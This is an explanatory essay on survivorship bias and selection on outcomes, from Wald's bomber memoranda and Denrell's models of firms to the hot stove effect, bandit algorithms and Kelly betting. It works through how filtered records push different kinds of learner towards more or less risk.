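# Survivorship bias in training data and whether it makes learning systems take more risk

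## How success filters what a learner sees

Survivorship bias is the error of learning from a record that is missing cases that failed or vanished, without allowing for their absence. The usual illustration comes from the Second World War. In the version that the mathematics magazine Plus tells, a team examines bombers returning from missions, finds most of the damage on the wings and tail, and concludes that those parts need reinforcing. Abraham Wald, a statistician on the team, objects that they have seen only the planes that returned. Those planes may have returned because they were hit where a plane can withstand damage, in which case the armour should go where they have no holes.

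Part of this story is documented. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found only two sources for it: eight technical memoranda by Wald, and a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, his colleague in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which mentions the aircraft work briefly and vaguely. Casselman first judged most of the popular account to be "plausible reconstruction", then added a postscript after another statistician pointed out a further note by Wallis. That note confirms the core of the story, that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald, assuming hits in combat fell evenly, worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of each part. Neither source describes a dramatic meeting or shows the air force moving its armour. Casselman also holds that Wald offered no advice on what to do, which is a slight overstatement,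 because Wald wrote in the last memorandum that its conclusions "can be used as guides for locating protective armor".

Retellings of Wald's work have added invented details and errors. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web conferences, who put invented dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft around 2005. Ho and Beyan (2020), in *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle*, a guide for data scientists, do not mention Wald and attribute the mistaken recommendation to researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses. The Center's actual role was to publish Wald's memoranda in 1980.

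The memoranda are more useful than the legend, because they set out what it takes to learn from survivors. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, works through an example with hypothetical data. Of 400 planes, 359 return: 240 without a hit, and 119 with 202 hits between them. Wald starts with the chance q that a plane survives a single hit, wherever it lands, and assumes that earlier hits do not weaken the plane. A share q² of the planes that take two hits will then return, a share q³ of those that take three, and so on. Write a₀ for the share of all 400 planes that return unhit, a₁ for the share that return with one hit, and so on up to four. Dividing a₂ by q² recovers the share of planes that took two hits in the first place, including those that never came back. Added up, these shares must equal the share of planes that took any hits:

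a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + a₄/q⁴ = 1 − a₀

The solution is q = 0.85, the chance that a plane survives a hit. Wald then estimates this chance for each part of the plane by comparing the part's share of the hits on returning planes with its share of the plane's area. The engines make up 26.9% of the area but carry only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. The chance of surviving an engine hit is therefore 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61, so an engine hit brings the plane down 39% of the time. The fuselage carries more than its share of the hits on returning planes, and a hit there brings the plane down 5% of the time.

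This calculation needs the number of planes that set out and the spread of hits in combat, neither of which comes from the damaged planes. Wald shows that nothing can replace the spread of hits. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning planes is in the first. The survivors' damage would look the same whether the enemy never hit the second area or every hit there was fatal. Wald proposed calculating the spread from the dispersion of the guns or measuring it by firing dummy bullets. Analysts later used the method on data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam, according to the publisher's note to Wald's work. Someone who has data only on the survivors, and does not know how many others set out or what they did, cannot use this method.

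### Selection on outcomes

Survivorship bias is one kind of selection bias, the wider class of errors that come from how cases enter a sample. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A structural approach to selection bias*, argue that the many examples in epidemiology share one causal structure. The analyst looks only at cases with a certain value of a variable that is a common effect of the exposure under study (or a cause of it) and the outcome (or a cause of it). *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls such a variable a "collider" because two causal arrows meet in it.

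In survivorship bias, the collider is presence in the record, because a firm's strategy and its luck both affect whether it survives to be studied. Strategy and luck may be unrelated among all the firms that ever started, but they are related among the survivors, since a firm that chose a risky strategy and survived was probably lucky. Anyone who studies the survivors will therefore tend to credit the risky strategy with results that came from luck.

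Selection on outcomes means keeping or dropping a case according to how it turned out. The success threshold is the result a case must reach to enter the record. It can be low, such as staying in business, or high, such as being among the ten best funds of the decade. Even a fairly low threshold can badly distort a simple estimate. *How should we interpret conclusions of TKI-stopping studies*, a commentary on trials in which leukaemia patients stop taking their drugs, gives the example of an imaginary marathon with 1,000 starters. A cameraman at kilometre 30 counts 200 runners going past, and 100 people finish. Based on the runners he sees, he would conclude that half the field completes the race, but only a tenth does.

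Cases go missing in several ways:

- Failures cease to exist. A survey of a city's restaurants contains none of those that closed last year.
- People record a result only when it is good. In research on the fatty particles that carry genetic material into cells, laboratories mostly publish the formulations that worked, as *Lipid Nanoparticles for Gene Therapy* reports, so a model that learns from the literature sees few of the others.
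- Successes attract writers. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, used simulations and the archive of the New York Times to show that studying only practices that were once popular biases estimates of what makes a practice popular.
- Developers filter training sets. A laboratory has a language model attempt a mathematics problem fifty times, then trains it on the attempts that reached the right answer.
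- An author picks examples to fit a story. A book in praise of boldness profiles the founders who left university and grew rich.
- A learner avoids what once went badly. A diner who falls ill after one meal never goes back, and never finds out that the kitchen is usually good.

Some of these gaps are much easier to close than others. The laboratory that threw away forty wrong answers can put them back, old notebooks may still hold the failed formulations, and a closed restaurant may still appear in a business register. The diner's missing meals can't be recovered because they never took place. This last case, the hot stove effect, also hides good results instead of bad ones, so it pushes the learner towards caution.

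A gap in the record does harm only if the learner ignores it, and people often do. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, thinks statistical techniques could correct for a shortage of data on failures, but that psychological biases are a more insidious problem (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). Two pilot studies in *Learning in a noisy world* provide some evidence for this. Participants who were trying to learn how to communicate effectively judged the same material more informative when they believed it had led to success rather than failure. They tended to assume that lucky successes are rare.

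### Three kinds of learner

Machines have no such psychology, but how a filtered record affects them depends heavily on how they learn. A policy is the rule a learning agent uses to choose its actions, and it is often probabilistic, such as "at an amber light, brake nine times in ten". The behaviour policy is the one that produced the data, for example the habits of the human drivers whose trips fill a log. A reward is a number that scores a result, and an agent may collect many rewards in one attempt. A stochastic environment is one where the same action can lead to different results by chance. For example, overtaking on a blind bend usually ends safely but sometimes kills someone. Without such chance, one recorded success would be good evidence that the action works in that situation, and the missing failures would matter much less.

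A frequency imitator copies actions in proportion to how often they appear in the record, without estimating their value. Success conditioning trains a policy to imitate the actions taken in successful attempts, so it is frequency imitation on a filtered record. A value estimator uses the record to predict the result of each action and picks the action with the best prediction. Return conditioning reverses this prediction: developers train a model to predict an action from the total reward that followed it, then give the model a high reward as input.

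Suppose 100 firms sell a steady product and earn 10 each. Another 100 sell a new product, of which 25 earn 30 each and 75 earn nothing and close. The new product earns 7.5 per firm on average, which is less than the steady one, and its returns vary more.

| Learner | Complete record | Closed firms missing | Only firms that earned 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency imitator | novelty 50% of the time | novelty 20% of the time | novelty always |
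| Value estimator | steady product (10 against 7.5) | novelty (30 against 10) | novelty, the only option on record |
| Return-conditioned model, asked for 30 | novelty always | novelty always | novelty always |

When the closed firms drop out, the frequency imitator becomes more cautious, because the novelty now accounts for only 25 of the 125 firms left. The value estimator, given the same 125 firms, switches to the novelty. If the threshold rises to 20, the imitator always picks the novelty, because no firm with a steady product earned that much. In the bottom row, a model conditioned on a return of 30 picks the novelty even when the data include every failure, because every firm that earned 30 had bet on it. The 75 firms that made the same bet and closed don't affect this choice, because they didn't earn 30.

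The example is extreme because the steady product never varies and the novelty is either a complete success or a complete failure. Still, it shows that leaving failures out of the data does not always make a learner take more risk.

### Three meanings of "risk-taking"

Risk-seeking behaviour means choosing the more variable option, for whatever reason, although its true average result is no better. One possible cause is a taste for variance. The chooser knows that the new option averages 7.5 and the alternative guarantees 10, but bets on the new option anyway, as people do when they buy lottery tickets.

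Mistaken optimism can lead a learner that is indifferent to risk to make the same choice as one that seeks it. The value estimator in the table compares only averages. It picks the novelty because the closed firms are missing and the average on record is 30. Supplying the missing results separates the two causes. Once the closures are back in the record, the value estimator returns to the steady product, whereas a gambler who likes long odds still picks the novelty.

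Some gambles are worth taking. If the successful novelties earned 60 instead of 30, the bet would average 15, and a firm that could bear the loss would be right to make it. A value estimator that never saw the closures would also recommend the bet, and this time the recommendation would be correct, though its estimate of 60 would still be four times too high. A learner trained on successes may therefore gamble a lot without making a mistake. To tell whether it has made one, we need the true results of the options it turned down as well as the one it took.

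The standard for comparison is balanced behaviour, which means weighing every result an option can lead to by its true probability and by how much it matters to the chooser. This is different from caution. An investor with a thousand small stakes can reasonably go by averages, while someone staking next month's rent may refuse a bet with a better average because they can't afford to lose. Copying winners can also be consistent with balance. *A normative theory of luck* points out that the most successful may be both luckier and better than the rest, in which case imitating them can be a sensible shortcut. How sensible it is depends on how much of their success was luck.

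### What would show that missing failures are the cause

The concern that survivorship bias encourages risk-taking is an old one in management research. The Stanford Graduate School of Business article warns that aspiring managers who emulate those at the top might take the same ill-advised risks as people who never got promoted. Denrell also expressed this concern in a mathematical model of firms. For the claim to hold for learning systems generally, missing failures must distort what the system learns from the record, and that distortion must change what it chooses. Proof that a database of funds overstates the average return supports only the first condition.

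The cleanest test would be to train the same learner separately on three versions of a record: the complete one, one without the failures, and one with the same number of cases removed at random. The third is needed because removing failures also shrinks the record, and having less data may by itself change how the learner behaves. The experimenter would also need to know the true results of every option. If the missing failures are responsible for the gap in behaviour, it should narrow as the experimenter puts them back, or when the learner corrects for them much as Wald did. It should also be smaller in settings where chance plays little part.

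The test has to be able to show that removing failures from the record does not increase risk-taking. Some learners may become more cautious without the failures, as the frequency imitator does in the middle column of the table, and others may not change. If a learner takes as much risk after training on the complete record as on the filtered one, something other than the filtering explains its risk-taking.

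## What models predict when failures are missing

The argument that missing failures make risk look attractive comes from a 2003 paper by Jerker Denrell, *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. Vicarious learning means learning from what happens to others. Denrell argues that a risky practice may seem to improve performance among surviving organisations, even if it makes no difference across all the organisations that tried it.

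Books on success are often criticized for looking for what winners have in common without checking whether losers had it too. Denrell illustrates this error by telling students that all successful executives brush their teeth, according to Krakovsky's Stanford article (2004). An analyst can avoid the error by comparing survivors with one another, since no one can tell whether brushing helps from a sample in which everyone brushes. Denrell argues that this comparison can mislead too. Among the surviving firms, those that took risks really did do better than those that didn't.

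In the version of this model that Denrell, Fang and Liu give in a later survey, *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, each firm's performance is drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with its own mean and variance, and a firm survives only if its performance exceeds a threshold. The survivors' average performance then rises with the variance, because more variable firms are more likely to do either very well or very badly, and the threshold removes only those that did badly. In line with this, the survey cites evidence that firms whose return on assets is far above or below their industry's average tend to have more variable returns than firms near the average.

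Researchers in finance had already found related effects. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) showed that in a sample of only surviving mutual funds, the relationship between volatility and returns can make past performance appear to predict future performance. *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) found that looking only at securities that survive generally creates a spurious relationship between their total risk and their observed return.

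Denrell extends the argument to practices that are not openly risky but still make results more variable. Among existing organisations, unreliable practices will look better than reliable ones, uninformed practices better than informed ones, and concentrated spending better than diversified spending. For example, firms that enter new markets without researching them will sometimes choose excellent markets and sometimes hopeless ones. If the firms that choose hopeless markets close, research will look like a waste of money when only the survivors are studied.

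Concentrating money in one project can increase risk without increasing the average return. Suppose a project earns 10 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. A firm that puts all its money into one such project faces that full spread. A firm that divides its money equally among sixteen unrelated projects of this kind also earns 10 on average, but its standard deviation is only 5, because good and bad results partly cancel and the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of projects. Popular business books advise firms to focus on a single core business, and they can name many successful firms that did. In Krakovsky's article, Denrell replies that some focused firms do very badly over time, and the article gives Kodak and Xerox as examples. Denrell got the idea for the research at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs, where the speaker praised their persistence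 and their ability to win support from sceptics. He thought that people also need these qualities to fail spectacularly, since someone who sticks with a bad project and persuades others to pay for it will lose a lot of money.

### An example with 1,000 firms

Suppose 1,000 firms start in the same year. The 500 cautious ones earn 10 each. The 500 bold ones each have an equal chance of earning 30 or losing 10, so they also average 10. Every firm that makes a loss closes and leaves the record.

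The record now holds 500 cautious firms averaging 10 and 250 bold firms averaging 30. A value estimator chooses boldness because its recorded average is higher. The estimator is again too optimistic, because bold firms have an even chance of a loss and their true average is no higher than that of cautious firms. A frequency imitator trained on the same record shifts toward caution, as it did with the new product. Bold firms made up 50% of those that started but only 33% of those that survived, so the imitator chooses boldness a third of the time.

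If the record includes only firms that earned more than 20, it contains 250 firms, all of them bold. Both learners then copy the bold firms, so whether they disagree depends on the threshold.

*Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) models investors who make an error similar to the value estimator's. They look up past projects that gave the same signal as the one on offer, average their returns, and invest if the average exceeds the cost. Projects that nobody funded have no returns, so the average leaves them out. When better signals go with higher returns, the investors become overoptimistic and invest too much. Adding fully rational investors makes the others even more overoptimistic, presumably because the rational ones fund better projects and so raise the average that everyone else sees.

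### How the threshold changes the result

Real strategies rarely have only two outcomes, so the firms with one project and with sixteen make a better example, if their results follow a normal distribution. The sixteen-project firms are cautious, with a mean result of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The single-project firms are bold, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 20. Equal numbers of each start.

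| Threshold | Cautious firms that pass | Bold firms that pass | Average of cautious survivors | Average of bold survivors | Bold share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 10.3 | 20.2 | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 14.0 | 26.0 | 50% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 21.9 | 32.8 | 93% |
| 30 | 0.003% | 15.9% | 31.1 | 40.5 | over 99.9% |

The bold survivors have the higher average at every threshold, so the value estimator always chooses the bold strategy. The frequency imitator chooses it less than half the time when the threshold is 0 and almost always when the threshold is 20. It starts choosing the bold strategy more than half the time when the threshold passes 10, the true mean of both strategies.

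To see why, write μ for the true mean, σ for the standard deviation and c for the threshold. A firm's result is μ + σZ, where Z is its luck, a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The firm passes if Z is greater than α, where

α = (c − μ)/σ

When the threshold differs from the mean, a larger σ moves α towards zero and the pass rate towards 50%. The pass rate falls if the threshold is below the mean, because α is negative and almost every firm passes when σ is small. It rises if the threshold is above the mean, because α is positive and almost no firm passes when σ is small. If the threshold equals the mean, half the firms pass whatever σ is.

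The average result of the survivors is μ + σλ(α). Here λ(α) is the average luck of the firms that pass, which for a normal distribution equals φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α)), the height of the bell curve at α divided by the area under it to the right of α. The rate at which the survivors' average changes with σ is

λ(α) × [1 + α² − αλ(α)]

The first factor is always positive. The bracket is positive when α is zero or negative. When α is positive, a standard bound on the tail of the normal distribution gives λ(α) < α + 1/α, so αλ(α) < 1 + α² and the bracket is also positive.

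When the true means are equal, the survivors' average always rises with variance, but the pass rate rises with variance only if the threshold is above the mean. This is why the two learners disagree when the record includes everyone who stayed in business and agree when it includes only the top performers.

Some of these results hold even when outcomes aren't normally distributed. If the bold strategy's outcomes have the same distribution as the cautious one's, but stretched around the same mean, the result for pass rates holds for any shape of distribution. The result for averages does too, as long as the threshold is no higher than the mean. At high thresholds, the survivors' averages depend on the tails of the distribution. If extreme outcomes follow a power law, which makes them far more common than a normal distribution does, the survivors of both strategies can have about the same average,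 although many more of the bold firms survive.

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, derived the rule for pass rates in a model of hiring and college admissions. Two groups of candidates have the same distribution of true quality, but the selector's estimates are noisier for one group. A selector who takes the candidates with the highest estimates will over-represent the noisier group when taking fewer than half of all candidates, and under-represent it when taking more than half. This is equivalent to the rule that a cut-off above the mean favours variance, because such a cut-off admits fewer than half of the candidates. Emelianov and colleagues call selecting fewer than half the most common case.

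Leaving out failures can raise the share of bold firms in the record much more than it can lower it. With a threshold below the mean, at least half the bold firms pass and at most all the cautious ones do. If both strategies start out equally common, the bold share therefore can't fall below a third, the limit that the 1,000 firms reached. A threshold above the mean puts no such limit on how far the bold share can rise. If only 5% of firms start out bold, they make up 42% of those that earn more than 20, and their share keeps rising with the threshold. The same holds when the threshold is the reward a developer requires before keeping an example for training. In the extreme case, where the record includes only the top ten from 500 bold and 500 cautious firms, all ten will almost certainly be bold, and so will the bottom ten, which the record omits.

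### When the bold strategy is truly worse or better

Both strategies have had the same true mean so far, so a learner that aims only for the highest average neither gains nor loses by choosing the bold one. Data from survivors can also hide large differences between true means. Among the 1,000 firms, the bold survivors average 30 however many bold firms fail. If 99% of the bold firms failed, the bold strategy's true average would be a loss of 9.6. The record would still contain five bold firms earning 30, and a value estimator would still choose the bold strategy unless it discounted averages based on so few cases. The frequency imitator would choose it about 1% of the time.

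Normal distributions give a similar result. Suppose the cautious firms are as in the table, but the bold ones lose 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. With a threshold of 0, only 16% of the bold firms survive, and those survivors average 10.5, slightly more than the cautious survivors' 10.3. A value estimator would therefore pick the bold strategy, with a true average of −20, over the cautious one, with a true average of 10. The imitator is much safer here, because removing the failed firms cuts the bold share of its record from 50% to 14%.

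The imitator does badly when boldness is worth the risk. If the bold firms average 15, again with a standard deviation of 20, the value estimator now makes the better choice, though its estimate of 22.8 is too high. The imitator chooses boldness only 44% of the time, less often than the original firms did, although boldness is better on average. A strategy's pass rate depends on how many standard deviations its mean lies above the threshold. The cautious mean of 10 is two standard deviations above zero, so the bold strategy would need a mean of 40 to pass as often.

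*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) notes that this effect is well known in evolutionary theory, where selection can work against the trait with the highest expected performance if its performance is also highly variable. Management theorists have made the same argument about firms' practices.

A high threshold removes the imitator's protection. When the record contains only results above 20, a bold strategy with a true mean of 0 passes 16% of the time and the cautious one 2.3%, so 87% of the examples the imitator copies are bold. The bold strategy's mean would have to fall to −20 before the two passed equally often. An imitator trained on top performers can therefore be as wrong about a ruinous strategy as a value estimator trained on everyone who stayed in business.

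### What the failure rate adds

One remedy is to give the learner the number of firms that failed. This is enough for the frequency imitator. If half the bold firms closed, it can count each bold survivor twice, which brings the 250 bold firms back to 500 and the bold share back to 50%. It will then reproduce what all the firms did, including those that failed.

The value estimator also needs data on how much the failed firms lost. Half the bold firms earned 30 and the other half lost unknown amounts, so the true average for bold firms is below 15, but it may or may not be above the cautious firms' 10. If each failure is entered as a zero, the estimated average is 15 and the learner still chooses the bold strategy. The estimate falls to the correct figure of 10 only when each failure is entered as a loss of 10.

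Assumptions can fill this gap if they happen to be right. Suppose a learner knows that the threshold is 0, that 69.1% of the bold firms passed, that the survivors average 20.2, and that results follow a bell curve. The pass rate implies that the mean is half a standard deviation above the threshold. The survivors' average then implies a standard deviation of 20 and a mean of 10. Wald's method for bombers also relied on an assumption. If the bad results are worse than the bell curve predicts, the learner will still overrate the bold strategy.

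The failure rate itself can be hard to obtain. Krakovsky reports Denrell's observation that companies with unsuccessful strategies either go out of business or change their approach. Suppose that of the 250 bold firms that lost money, 100 close and 150 become cautious firms. A register of closures then shows that 100 of 350 bold firms failed, or 29%, although the strategy failed half the time. Even a value estimator given the size of each loss would estimate the average value of boldness at 18.6. The 150 converts also add to the number of cautious firms, so the imitator's bold share drops to 28%.

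Selection in several stages makes the problem worse. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on models that predict the safety of candidate drugs, breaks down the chance that a compound with given features reaches the archive:

chance of being on record = r × a₁ × a₂ × … × a_K

Each a is the share of compounds entering a stage that pass it, and r is the share of fully tested compounds whose results are reported. If half the compounds pass each of three stages, and results are reported for 80% of those that pass all three, one compound in ten reaches the archive. Someone who knew these shares could count each recorded compound ten times to stand in for the missing ones. But chemists decide what to advance partly on early test results and expert judgement, so the compounds they drop may differ from those they keep in ways that also affect safety. According to the paper, such selection can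 make it impossible to recover the missing outcomes from the archive alone. Weighting also can't help with a type of compound that never reaches the archive.

### When skill matters

In the examples so far, luck alone decided which bold firms survived. Suppose instead that bold firms with skilled managers earned 30, and that all other bold firms lost 10 and failed. The survivors' average of 30 is then an accurate forecast for a bold newcomer with skilled managers, but a bold newcomer without them will lose 10. The forecast is wrong for the unskilled newcomer only because the record omits the unskilled firms that tried the same thing.

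A gamble can also have lasting effects. The survey by Denrell, Fang and Liu describes Barnett's model of why organisations exposed to more competition later become more viable. Competition pushes firms into actions whose results they can't foresee, and these permanently raise or lower a firm's viability, with an average effect of zero. The survivors are more viable than firms never exposed, so an investor choosing among existing firms would be right to prefer them, but a founder would be wrong to seek out competition for the same benefit, because it does nothing for the average entrant. If the effects lasted only a year, the investor would be disappointed too, because the 250 bold firms that earned 30 would average 10 the next year if they took the same gamble again.

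When results combine skill and luck, how well a learner can filter out luck by studying only the top performers depends on how common extreme luck is. Denrell and colleagues simulated groups of 50 firms in which skill is either high (1) or low (0) with equal chance and performance is skill plus luck. Each firm keeps the same luck for life, and in every period new firms replace the lowest-performing tenth. With normally distributed luck, the share of skilled firms rises over time. When luck follows a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which makes extreme values much more common, the share rises at first and then falls back to nearly 50%. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

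Performance never changes in this version of the model, so surviving longer is equivalent to scoring above a higher threshold, and the same pattern appears in a single round. If half the firms are skilled and luck is normally distributed, skilled firms make up 76% of those that score above 1 and 94% of those that score above 3. With long-tailed luck, the figures are 67% and 59%, and only 53% of firms that score above 10 are skilled. A firm with a score of 10 has had extraordinary luck whether it is skilled or not, so the score is weak evidence of skill. When Denrell and colleagues had each firm draw new luck every period, the share of skilled firms rose under both distributions, because one lucky draw isn't enough to survive many independent tests.

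Denrell describes another reason to distrust top rankings, based on work with Liu published in 2012. When early success makes later success more likely, the highest performers don't have the highest expected skill, because an extreme result is a sign that early success strongly affected later results.

In these results, skill is unrelated to risk-taking, but variance still affects which firms the learner copies. Emelianov and colleagues found that in a single round of selection, taking the same share of candidates from the high-variance and low-variance groups always yields higher average true quality than ranking everyone together, because high scores in the noisier group are due more to noise. A learner could therefore copy the top tenth of the bold firms and the top tenth of the cautious ones, instead of the top tenth overall. The firms it copied would be more skilled on average if the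 bold firms' extra variance is pure luck and the two groups are equally skilled.

One test suggests that skill is often hard to detect in the success of well-known firms. *Good, great, or lucky?* (2010) examined 209 firms that served as case studies in nine management books, comparing each firm's return on assets over time with that of its peers. Only nine had done significantly better. Some of the 209 were cautionary examples that no one would expect to do better, and a few years of accounts may be too little to distinguish a firm's real skill from luck. Even so, most of the firms that readers were supposed to learn from had records that chance could have produced.

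## Why learning and competition can also favour caution

In the models so far, learners watched other firms, and each firm usually gambled once. Changing either assumption can lead to caution instead. A learner that relies on its own trials may abandon a gamble after early bad luck, and firms that must survive year after year rarely do so by luck alone.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never sits on one again, not even a cold one. In repeated choices between a safe and a risky option, the same habit produces a bias against the risky one, as Fujikawa notes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, explored how ordinary learning can produce this caution, which people usually attribute to a dislike of risk or change.

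Take a learner that chooses every year between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 30 or loses 10 with equal chance. Both options average 10. The learner knows what the sure option pays but knows nothing about the gamble, so it tries the gamble first and sticks with it as long as its results average at least 10. An unlucky run goes like this:

1. In year one the gamble loses 10. The learner now values the gamble at −10, which is 20 too low.
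2. In year two the learner takes the sure 10. The gamble would have paid 30, but the learner doesn't find out.
3. In year three the learner has the same estimate as before, so it takes the sure 10 again, and it does so every year from then on.

A learner that wins 30 in year one overestimates the gamble by just as much, but it keeps gambling and so corrects the error. Half of all learners quit after one try. Only a quarter are still gambling after ten years, and 8% after a hundred. Every learner that has quit believes the gamble averages less than 10. Across all learners, the average estimate after three years is 3.3.

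This learner is cautious because it is mistakenly pessimistic, even though it does not dislike risk and calculates its averages correctly. Studying survivors has the opposite effect, mistaken optimism.

Denrell developed a formal theory of the effect in 2007. A risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average and a symmetric distribution, even if it follows the best policy for learning. Trying a worse gamble lowers the learner's payoff, so even an ideal learner stops trying a gamble after enough bad results, and sometimes those results were just bad luck.

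The theory also shows that learners can come to favour a negatively skewed gamble, one with frequent small gains and rare large losses. Suppose the gamble pays 12 nine times in ten and loses 8 once in ten, which again averages 10. After five tries, 59% of learners have never had a loss, so they value the gamble at 12 and keep choosing it. With the symmetric gamble, only 31% are still playing by then. The lucky 59% make much the same error as someone who studies only survivors, except that the failures missing from their data haven't happened yet. Their preference for the gamble weakens as they experience losses.

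Learners also take more risk when they can see forgone payoffs, meaning what the options they turned down would have paid. The unlucky learner above would have seen the gamble pay 30 in year two, raised its estimate to 10 and gone back to gambling. It could get the same information from others who are still gambling. If all of them report their results, the learner's estimate will approach 10, but if only the winners do, it will rise towards 30, and the learner will go from underestimating the gamble to overestimating it.

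The effect also occurs when the learner samples an option less after a bad start, without quitting altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that sees two results from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. It takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative, and then averages all the results. If the first two average 1, the ten new results bring the expected final average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, the single new result brings it up only to −2/3.

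Over many such learners, the final average is −0.14 when the standard deviation is 1 and −0.71 when it is 5. The bias grows in proportion to the spread, so a learner that samples two equally good options this way tends to underrate the more variable one. The bias disappears as results accumulate. Bayesian learners, which account for sample size, are right on average, but Denrell shows that most of them still end up with estimates that are too low.

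### Caution in a learning algorithm

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, found the same bias in ε-greedy, a widely used algorithm. It usually picks the option with the best average so far, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking at random. In their example, one option always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal chance. They proved that if ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring, the probability that it picks the safe option approaches one.

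This happens because the running total of the risky lever's payoffs changes faster when it is positive than when it is negative. While the total is positive, the algorithm pulls that lever almost every round, so the total soon falls back to zero. Once the total is negative, the algorithm pulls the lever only when it explores, so the total can stay negative for a very long time.

This proof applies only when the safe option's payoff never varies. In simulations where both options' payoffs vary, the algorithm still favours the steadier one, but not exclusively. It can also favour the safe option for a while when the risky one is better. Haupt and Narayanan describe two corrections that make the algorithm risk-neutral. One gives more weight to payoffs from options the algorithm was unlikely to choose at the time, and the other adds a bonus to the estimates of options with few trials.

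An uncorrected algorithm of this kind would log mostly safe choices. A frequency imitator trained on that log would therefore be cautious even if nobody had removed any failures.

Some evidence of the hot stove effect comes from outside models. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the research, describes Dittmar and Duchin's study of the careers of chief executives and finance chiefs. Managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This fits the hot stove effect, but the managers may instead have come to dislike risk more, or have learned something true about debt.

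### When selection repeats

In the one-round example, 250 of 500 bold firms closed. If the survivors face the same 50% chance of closing every year, their number keeps halving, while all 500 cautious firms stay in business.

| Years | Bold firms expected to remain | Bold share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 250 | 33% |
| 2 | 125 | 20% |
| 5 | 16 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

After ten years, there is a 61% chance that no bold firm is left. A frequency imitator trained on the surviving firms will almost never choose to be bold.

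This can happen even when cautious firms sometimes fail. If the firms from the earlier example draw a new result every year and close after any loss, 79% of the cautious, sixteen-project firms last ten years, compared with 2.5% of the bold, single-project ones. The bold share of survivors falls from 41% after one year to 3% after ten.

Repetition protects the value estimator much less. A bold firm that has lasted ten years has earned 30 a year, so the estimator still values boldness at 30 unless no bold firm is left. If 50,000 firms of each kind started, about 49 bold ones would last ten years. Each would have earned 300 in total, against 100 for each cautious firm, so bold firms would also fill a list of the top ten.

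### Why compounding works against variance

Variance can hurt investors even if they never go bankrupt, because gains and losses multiply. Suppose an investor's wealth grows by 50% in a good year and shrinks by 40% in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The average return is 5% a year, but one good year and one bad year turn 100 into 90. After ten of each, 35 is left, while someone earning a steady 3% over the same 20 years would have 181.

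Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The change in the logarithm of wealth adds up from period to period, as *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) explains, so in the long run an investor's growth depends on the average of that change. Unless returns swing very widely, this is roughly

long-run growth ≈ μ − σ²/2

where μ is the average return and σ its standard deviation. Here μ is 0.05 and σ is 0.45, which gives a loss of about 5% a year.

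The average wealth of many such investors still grows by 5% a year, because a few become extremely rich. After twenty years, about a quarter of them are ahead of the steady saver, and a list of the richest people would include only these investors. The typical investor has lost most of their original stake.

Taking too little risk also slows growth. The next table shows a bettor with a 60% chance of winning each bet, who gains or loses the amount staked.

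| Share of wealth staked | Average growth per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

The Kelly rule is to choose the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth, which here is 20%. A bettor who stakes half has a higher average result but will almost certainly end up with next to nothing, while one who stakes 5% survives but falls further and further behind the Kelly bettor.

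### Which investors and firms survive

Economists have long used survival to defend the assumption that people in markets behave rationally. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that happened to maximise profits would prosper and the others would lose their resources. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review later work on this idea, including their own 1992 model. In that model investors trade with one another, so prices depend on who holds the wealth. If one investor's rule gives the highest expected growth in share of wealth, that investor eventually owns everything.

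An investor has such a rule if they hold correct beliefs, value wealth by its logarithm, as the Kelly rule implies, and save at least as much as anyone else. Rational investors with a different attitude to risk can lose everything to irrational ones whose choices happen to produce faster growth.

Later work reached a different conclusion about attitudes to risk. Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, studied investors who plan their saving and spending in complete markets, meaning markets where investors can trade a claim on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, summarise the result with a survival index:

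survival index = log β − I

Here β measures the investor's patience, and I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the true probabilities. An investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. Attitude to risk doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how strongly investors respond to differences in beliefs, but over a long enough period even a weak response leaves the less accurate investor with almost nothing.

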